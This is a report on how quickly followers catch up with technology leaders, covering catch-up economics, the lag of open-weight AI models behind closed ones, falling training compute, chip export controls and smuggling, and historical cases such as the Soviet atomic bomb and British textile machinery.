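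## The cost of catching up compared with the cost of leading

Most followers learn what they can from the leader's work without stealing it, and do the rest themselves. How long this takes depends on how much less effort is needed to do something second than to do it first.

### The advantages of backwardness

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialised late could grow faster than the pioneers had. A latecomer could import the newest machinery without paying for the decades of experiments that produced it, and the further behind a country was, the more it had to gain. Latecomers also needed to raise large sums quickly, which the big banks did in Germany and the state did in Russia.

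Economists later put the idea into formulas. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, made a follower's growth depend on its distance from the best technology:

follower's growth rate = c × (T − A) / A

In this model, T is the level of the best technology, A is the level the follower uses, and c is how quickly the follower absorbs new knowledge, which depends on education. A follower that is far behind grows quickly, then slows as it gets closer, until it grows as fast as the leader and stays a fixed distance behind.

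If the leader's technology doubles about once a year (a continuous growth rate of 0.7) and the follower's catch-up rate, c, is 1, the leader settles at 1.7 times the follower's level, a lead time of about nine months. If the leader's progress becomes ten times faster while c stays the same, the leader settles at eight times the follower's level, but the lead time falls to less than four months. If c also rises tenfold, the ratio returns to 1.7 and the lead time falls to about four weeks.

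This formula favors followers, because their learning speeds up without limit as the gap widens. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) compares it with a version that divides by T instead of A. The fraction then never exceeds one, so imitation alone can't make the follower grow faster than c. With c at 1, the follower could still keep pace with a leader that doubled once a year, though the leader would settle at 3.3 times the follower's level. If the leader grew ten times as fast, the follower would fall further behind every year, in lead time as well as capability. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that 27 countries had too little education in 1960 to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind over the next 35 years.

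### What imitation costs

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data from firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long. At that pace, a follower that began copying a product on the day it went on sale would finish about 17 months later if the leader had spent two years developing it.

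In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. This usually happened because the innovator had know-how from earlier work on related products, which the imitator had to build up. The central argument of *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) is that a firm can recognise and use outside knowledge only if it already knows something related, and that it learns most of that by doing its own research. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to tell which developments matter, and then see no reason to return. DeepSeek had this ability when OpenAI announced o1 because of its earlier work on reinforcement learning.

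Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, even though information travels more easily. Imperial Germany matched the new British battleship *Dreadnought* within a few years. China spent much longer trying to match American stealth fighters and, even with cyber espionage, struggled to make a good enough engine. Much of the knowledge it lacked was held by organisations with experience building earlier aircraft. Training a new AI model also takes experienced teams, even though a finished model is easy to copy.

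### How far behind AI followers are

The best public data on AI compare closed models, which companies let customers use but not download, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took that day's best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The lag averaged four months. It averaged six months when the open model had to score higher than the closed one, instead of statistically similar to it. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

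The lag has stayed about that long. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. Lags on launch day are therefore shorter than the average lag. Raschka's launch-day figures for other models range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130, and show no steady trend.

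The leading closed companies are much closer to each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's published scores in November 2025 with 153.5 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it in December with 153.7. Google led again in February with 156.6, and OpenAI in March with 157.7. The lead changed three times in less than four months, but some of those changes may be noise, because the margins were around a point and the uncertainty in each score is several points. A leader whose nearest rival is another of these companies might be weeks ahead.

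The measured capability gap depends heavily on which index is used. Raschka compared models on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, where the best closed model scored 368 and the best open one 337. On the same company's Intelligence Index, the two models scored 65 and 47, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The second gap looks much larger partly because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article also suggested that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and find American models harder to distil.

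### What the tests miss

How far a model lags behind the leaders varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published it in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company's network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treated the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

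AISI therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had found for open models released between January and September 2025. But closed models became much better at hacking in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match that jump. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, Raschka's method put it only 95 days behind overall. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry and AISI used different tests, so his result does not show that the lag had grown.

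Companies can also train their models towards public tests. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests that developers cannot see. If the same factor applied to Epoch AI's figure, the average lag would be nearly eight months. A smaller error may make the gap look too large, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers the models' scores on private tests.

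All these figures measure the lag behind models on sale. Companies can test or withhold a model for months before selling it, so the lag between their best internal systems could be longer or shorter than the public one.

Being months behind matters less if the older ability is already enough for the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Open models can also be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, which performed comparably on the short tasks.

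### How quickly catching up gets cheaper

The first project to reach a given level of ability usually uses far more compute to get there than later ones do. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, estimates how fast the compute needed falls. The researcher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. For each score level, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average across the levels.

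Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. This estimate comes from work on the main stage of training between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out more recent improvements in later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Progress at the frontier is how much further a leader could get with the same compute because its methods have improved, while catch-up progress is how much less compute someone now needs to repeat what a leader has already done. Followers can catch up more easily because they can train on the leader's answers and know the goal is reachable.

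The first model to reach a level may also use far more compute than necessary. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in the MIRI data to reach a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, a gap too large to be explained by a week's progress in methods.

The results vary between levels, from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. One critic, commenting on the MIRI essay, thought Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were responsible for most of the speed. The researcher removed both and got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim but still preferred the median. The same critic pointed out that newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests. Newer models also do more of their computing when they answer questions, which training compute figures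 don't include. Epoch AI had used a similar method and got a median of about tenfold, with a range from twofold to 400-fold, and considered it unreliable.

The MIRI researcher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 200-fold. In the same discussion, the critic's forecast was fairly close, a 13-fold fall over the following year for one level of ability.

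The essay's comparison of two Alibaba models supports a fast fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests and used about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. It cost more to run, however, because its answers were much longer. Epoch AI's published scores and compute estimates allow a similar comparison between companies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 against GPT-5's 150, a difference within the margin of error. It used about one eleventh of the compute, though Epoch AI describes its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative.

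Suppose a follower can afford a tenth of the compute that the leader used for today's best model. The time it needs to match that model, in months, is

12 × log(10) / log(yearly fall in compute needed)

The second column below gives the result. The third assumes that the follower's compute also doubles every year, and the last assumes that the follower starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute, which does not grow.

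| Yearly fall in compute needed | A tenth of the compute | A tenth, doubling every year | A hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 50 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 6 months | 13 months |

At the low end of the researcher's range, twofold, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need 40 months to reach the leader's current level. At the high end, 200-fold, it would need five months. The leader would have advanced further by then. If the leader always used ten times the follower's compute and the rate stayed the same, the follower would remain the same number of months behind.

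The calculation covers only the final training run. The follower must also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and staff, where its savings may be smaller. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If so, a follower could obtain some of that progress by generating examples with the leader's model, which would help explain why catching up is so fast.

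### Whether a follower could learn from a superintelligence

All of these measurements come from followers whose staff could understand what the leader had done. A superintelligence might develop training methods that no human researcher could follow. A follower that could absorb new methods only as fast as its human researchers could understand them would then resemble the countries that Benhabib and Spiegel thought had too little education to keep up.

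But the follower would have its own AI to do the studying. Whether that AI was good enough would depend on how much progress separated it from the leader's. At the pace of early 2026, a four-month lag amounted to about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If the leader's research became ten times faster before the follower's did, the leader would make as much progress in four months as it had previously made in 40. GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 37 months apart, scored 126 and 159 on that index. An AI as far behind the leader's as GPT-4 was behind GPT-5.5 Pro would be of little use in working out the leader's methods.

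A follower could copy some things without understanding them. It could make a drug from its formula, or train on the leader's answers without knowing how the leader's AI had reached them. It would still have to choose useful questions and throw out wrong answers. Wrong answers are easy to find when a computer can check a proof or test a program, but much harder to find in a military plan or a forecast. The follower would therefore probably catch up first in fields such as mathematics and programming. AI research might be one of these fields, since it is largely programming and experiments with measurable results.

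A superintelligence could also explain how it works, which no earlier technology could do. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that a firm builds up its understanding mostly through its own research. A follower with access to the leader's AI could ask it to teach the follower's researchers or design training for the follower's AI, though an aligned AI would refuse if its makers had told it to.

If the leader withheld its AI and published nothing, the follower would lose most of the advantages that make catching up easier than leading. It might still learn that superintelligence was possible, and could put more compute into finding out how to build it. But the fall of 16- to 60-fold a year comes from a period when leaders sold their models to anyone who paid, and a follower working alone would probably make slower progress. If its progress cut the compute needed threefold a year, a follower with a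 tenth of the leader's compute would take 25 months to match the leader's first superintelligence, unless its own AI was already good enough to speed up its research.

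## Hardware as a barrier to later projects

A follower that has learned the leader's methods still needs chips to train its own AI. It can copy a program in minutes, but it has to buy, rent or smuggle chips, or build an industry that makes them.

### Why hardware spreads slowly

An advanced AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. One company designs the chip, and another prints its circuits with lithography machines, which use light to draw patterns on silicon. Memory makers supply the stacks, and a packaging plant joins the parts. Running thousands of the finished chips then requires a data centre and enough electricity. A shortage at any step holds up the whole process.

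The most advanced chip factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so only a few firms run them (Prospect, *Who cares where chips come from?*, 2026). According to Stanford HAI (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, too many for any country to cover easily.

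### China's own chips

China has spent heavily on its chip industry, but its results show how much one missing step can limit production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of the H100 chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

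Memory is the main constraint for now. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

As China makes more memory, the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own until after 2030. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

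In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner was more optimistic about China's chances. He thought that its older manufacturing process was good enough, that its chips were only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's, and that electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would. China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Epoch AI's comparison puts the gap in value at roughly 3.4 times, a little above his estimate. But Aschenbrenner said it was an open question how many chips China could make, and so far it has made too few.

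### Who has the compute

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news article on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

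Countries other than the United States have little compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by the electricity it uses, assumes that by 2031 Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's compute, China 15 percent, and all other countries outside the United States 11 percent. That would leave about 69 percent for the United States.

Companies can rent computing power from abroad, so a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include rented chips in its estimate. One researcher added up every known source of supply, and another worked out how much compute China's AI models would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

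Ownership is also concentrated among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that the leading AI laboratories don't use most of the world's compute, so a laboratory that took the lead could expand quickly by renting or buying existing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have used their rising revenue and investment to increase their compute faster than the world total. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would struggle to outbid them. But some of the largest chip owners are building their own AI and might not rent to a laboratory that was about to overtake them.

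### Export controls and smuggling

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it relaxed them and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States.

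A House committee reported in November that 21 licences covered 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so these licences covered roughly as much compute as Huawei will produce in the whole year.

Most of those chips may never reach China. Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese processors and has held back approval for large imports, leaving around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a Georgetown University researcher who said that China had already been refusing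 most deliveries.

Smuggling has supplied a large share of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the amount smuggled in two ways. One started with known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and allowed for undetected ones. The other multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the amount each was likely to sell. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's guesses ran from 10 to 80 percent.

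Trade statistics also point to smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies could also legally rent banned chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a think-tank estimate that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to close this route. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that would give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to the equivalent of more than about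 750 H100s. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". China has promised countermeasures.

### Whether a compute advantage lengthens the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this effect will strengthen as AI does more of the research. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it blocked smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

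So far, a large advantage in compute has produced only a short lead. The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on public tests. Anthropic attributes the short lead to Chinese companies evading the controls and copying American models. There is some evidence of evasion. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If Anthropic is right and the November rule works, the Chinese lag should grow in 2027.

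Controls on new chips could take effect quickly because most of the world's compute is new. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold in the past year make up about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold. A follower with 10 percent of the world's compute that got no new chips would have only 4 percent a year later. The leader would likewise soon lose its advantage if it stopped getting most of the new supply.

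A ban also has a drawback for the leader, since it protects Chinese chipmakers from competition with Nvidia. The Chinese government wants this protection enough to turn away chips that the US government has licensed. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

### Turning AI into more hardware

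A leader could use its AI to improve the hardware supply. It could start with chip design, because existing factories can make chips with better designs. It could then find faster ways of making chips, and eventually use AI to run robots that build more factories, power plants and robots. Aschenbrenner expects this to produce economic growth of tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would far outgrow those of its rivals.

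The leader would need a head start of years to benefit much from the last step. Suppose its industry doubled every year, about the pace that Davidson guessed for physical capital just after AGI. If a follower with equal industry started growing at the same rate six months later, the leader's industry would stay about 40 percent larger. With a three-year head start, it would be eight times as large. But a follower that began with 50 percent more industry than the leader had started with could make up for the six-month delay. This is why China's ability to build power plants quickly matters, even though it is behind in chips.

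Automated researchers would also speed up some steps much more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in work that AI can do by reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Much of chip design is the first kind of work, but manufacturing is probably the second, because engineers have to test a new process on real silicon. A leader with much better AI might therefore have excellent designs within months but still have to wait years for new factories to make them in quantity.

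Sytsma's hardware moat requires the leader to spend enough of its extra income on hardware, but this spending helps only if there is more hardware to buy. As the leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more closely on total production. Epoch AI notes that companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and that speeding up production much further would require dramatic economic changes.

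The leader would also depend on materials and factories in other countries. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. An American leader would need TSMC's factories in Taiwan as well. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the United States. But a follower that controlled even one essential material could still delay the leader until the leader's AI found a substitute and somebody built a plant to produce it.

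### The problem of ever-cheaper hardware

Two trends affect how long a shortage of chips can hold back followers. Since 2010, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for any fixed level of performance about threefold a year. Suppose the leader's best model takes 1,000 units of compute to train today. If both trends continue, the leader's newest model in two years will take about 20,000 units, but a follower will need only about 110 to match today's model. A follower with 200 units could then match today's best model, but would be further than ever from having enough compute to train the newest one.

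Hardware can therefore keep a follower from catching up for as long as the leader keeps expanding, but it cannot keep a particular capability out of reach forever. The table covers a case in which the first superintelligence needs a million H100-equivalents to train, and a later project trains for the same length of time on far fewer chips. It uses the threefold rate and, for comparison, the 16-fold median from the catch-up study.

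| Later project's H100-equivalents | Wait if compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Wait if it falls 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 750 | 6.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 8 (a single server) | 11 years | 4.2 years |

These waits would be shorter with better chips and longer if the leader kept its methods secret. Algorithms might also reach a limit before a single server was enough. Nobody knows where that limit is, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at least human-level thinking does not seem to need a data centre.

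A leader that relied on scarce chips to keep its position would have to control them indefinitely, and more strictly each year. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, then in three years 750 H100s, the number at which the November rule begins to require a licence, could train a model that takes about 20,000 today. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary businesses. The rule already exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and chips bought for them might also be able to train other kinds of AI.

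Aschenbrenner models lasting control on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power ultimately backed the rules. Chips would be harder to control than bomb-grade uranium, which has few other uses, because phones, cars and games consoles all contain them. The leader would also need every country that makes chips to cooperate. Huawei's output in 2026 alone would be enough for more than a thousand clusters of 750 H100-equivalents.

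The leader might not need to stop every late project. A group that matched the first superintelligence ten years later could run only a few copies of it, while the leader would have far better AI and vastly more compute. The group would be unlikely to take the leader's place, but it might still cause enormous harm with a weapon that was cheap to make and expensive to defend against. Aschenbrenner worried about this with biological weapons, and suggested that North Korea's programme might be limited mainly by the abilities of its small group of top scientists. A leader that gave up controlling chips would need defences against such weapons before small projects could design them.

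## What past technology leads show

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for a little over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Few countries with a technological lead have had stronger reasons to keep it or a better chance of stopping a rival by force, so the case is relevant to whether a first lead could become permanent.

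### How the atomic monopoly ended

Most American experts expected their country's nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. Two months later, he told the Senate it would take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

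Groves knew more than the other forecasters of the Soviet bomb, but his forecast was further off than most. He knew the closely guarded secret that an Allied trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that an economy ruined by war could build a whole nuclear industry. Uranium shortages and the state of Soviet industry did slow the programme most. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful. It had few uses before the war, so few people had looked for it. Stalin also put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population.

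The Soviet atomic project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak, according to the philosopher Toby Ord (2022). An AI leader that relied on scarce chips could overestimate its lead as Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, did, by assuming that a rival would spend only what an ordinary government spends. However, the Soviet Union could prospect for uranium, and a rival could not get a chip industry that way.

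### What the Soviet Union discovered and what it stole

Soviet physicists had started studying how to build a nuclear bomb before any spying. Between 1939 and 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction and calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, reached a similar conclusion in 1940. The discoveries were not fully independent, because the Soviet pair relied on a paper Peierls had published. The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted the Soviet work.

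Spies gave the Soviet Union an estimated 10,000 pages on the British and American programmes. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the Soviets copied it for their first bomb. Historians disagree about how much time the espionage saved. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view that it saved months or even years, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Ord gives the usual range as one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because the Soviets learned in March 1943 that plutonium could fuel a bomb, which they would otherwise have found out in August 1945. If espionage saved one to two years, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

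Some of the most useful secrets were very short. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows down neutrons, and had concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they could not yet make. In 1943, spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. The Soviets reconsidered and almost immediately found a better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice.

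German scientists measured the properties of graphite wrongly and rejected it as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. British scientists had made the same error, but the Americans corrected them. The Germans never found out and had to rely on heavy water, which was very hard to obtain. A follower that makes one such mistake can therefore lose years unless it learns that another project took a different approach.

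Even with the stolen design, the Soviet crash programme took four years, while the Americans had needed about three years of full-scale effort. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, had first promised a bomb in 1947. Problems with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year, and the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. According to Holloway, finding a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved them a year on their first experimental reactor, about as much time as the lower estimate for all their spying.

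People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from this evidence. Ord thinks that a project with security as good as that of Los Alamos should still expect its key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security staff read letters and listened to telephone calls at the laboratory but caught no spies. Ord concedes that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, with help from foreign sympathisers who rarely wanted money, but he suggests that a belief in open technology could similarly motivate leakers. Kokotajlo stresses that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Both points can hold, because the Soviet Union got the ideas quickly but took longer to build the factories.

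### Why the monopoly did not become permanent

For most of the period, the United States had very few atomic bombs. In 1946, the stockpile held fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores that a bomb needs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), while planners estimated that it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The armed forces also lacked enough trained teams to assemble the bombs they had. The first bomber that could reach almost any target from American bases entered service in June 1948 and was not fully operational until 1951, according to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*.

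A few bombs might not have been enough to disarm the Soviet Union. One participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviets had recovered after losing much of their territory and army, and most of their manufacturing, to Germany in 1941 and 1942. But the American stockpile was small partly by choice. A government determined to preserve its monopoly could have built more bombs and kept more of its wartime specialists.

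According to the military historian Gentile, American leaders who favoured a preventive war were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful national ideal. Threats were also hard to use. Holloway says Stalin was determined to deny the United States any diplomatic benefit from the atomic bomb, and thought that showing weakness would only invite more pressure. Stalin did not expect a war soon, because the Americans were demobilising.

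The American advantage in destructive power kept growing after the nuclear monopoly ended. Holloway recalls a study by a Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, the Americans had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including far more powerful hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. The Soviet Union probably had about a tenth as many weapons, which was still enough to make attacking it extremely dangerous.

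The American lead in nuclear weapons was widest when the United States could no longer use it safely. An AI leader could face the same problem if its rivals caught up before it could turn its discoveries into working defences or weapons. A superintelligence that could direct factories might shorten that delay, but the atomic case is no guide to how much.

### Bostrom's list of technology races

Bostrom compared the gaps between the superpowers in six technologies that both thought important for military or symbolic reasons.

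| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
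| Missile whose warheads hit separate targets | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The length of a technology lead depends heavily on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 came only nine months after the American one, but Ord notes that it got most of its power from fission. Counting to the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb, in November 1955, makes the gap 36 months. For missiles, the definition can even change which country was first, because the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States did.

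The third and later countries to build a fission bomb were much slower. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974. A leader's position therefore depends mostly on the one or two rivals willing to make a huge effort, and in AI the United States and China are both willing.

Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might resemble AI more closely, because nobody has to build new factories to use them. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers knew its two central ideas from the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics who did not know about this work found the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1978. Secrecy could not protect the British lead of a few years from independent discovery.

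Much longer leads existed in the distant past. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years and made exporting silkworms or their eggs punishable by death. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition captured some eggs and four Chinese girls, and forced the girls to explain the craft. Bostrom takes such cases as evidence that technology now spreads faster than it used to.

### British textile machinery

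Britain tried harder than most leaders to keep a civilian technology at home. From 1718, the law forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad, and Parliament later extended the ban to textile workers. A 1774 act banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth, and later acts covered more machines.

Samuel Slater got around these laws in 1789. He had been an apprentice in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and he sailed to America without any drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought machines of a similar design but could not make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and the mill was spinning cotton by the end of 1790. Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so the lag was about 21 years.

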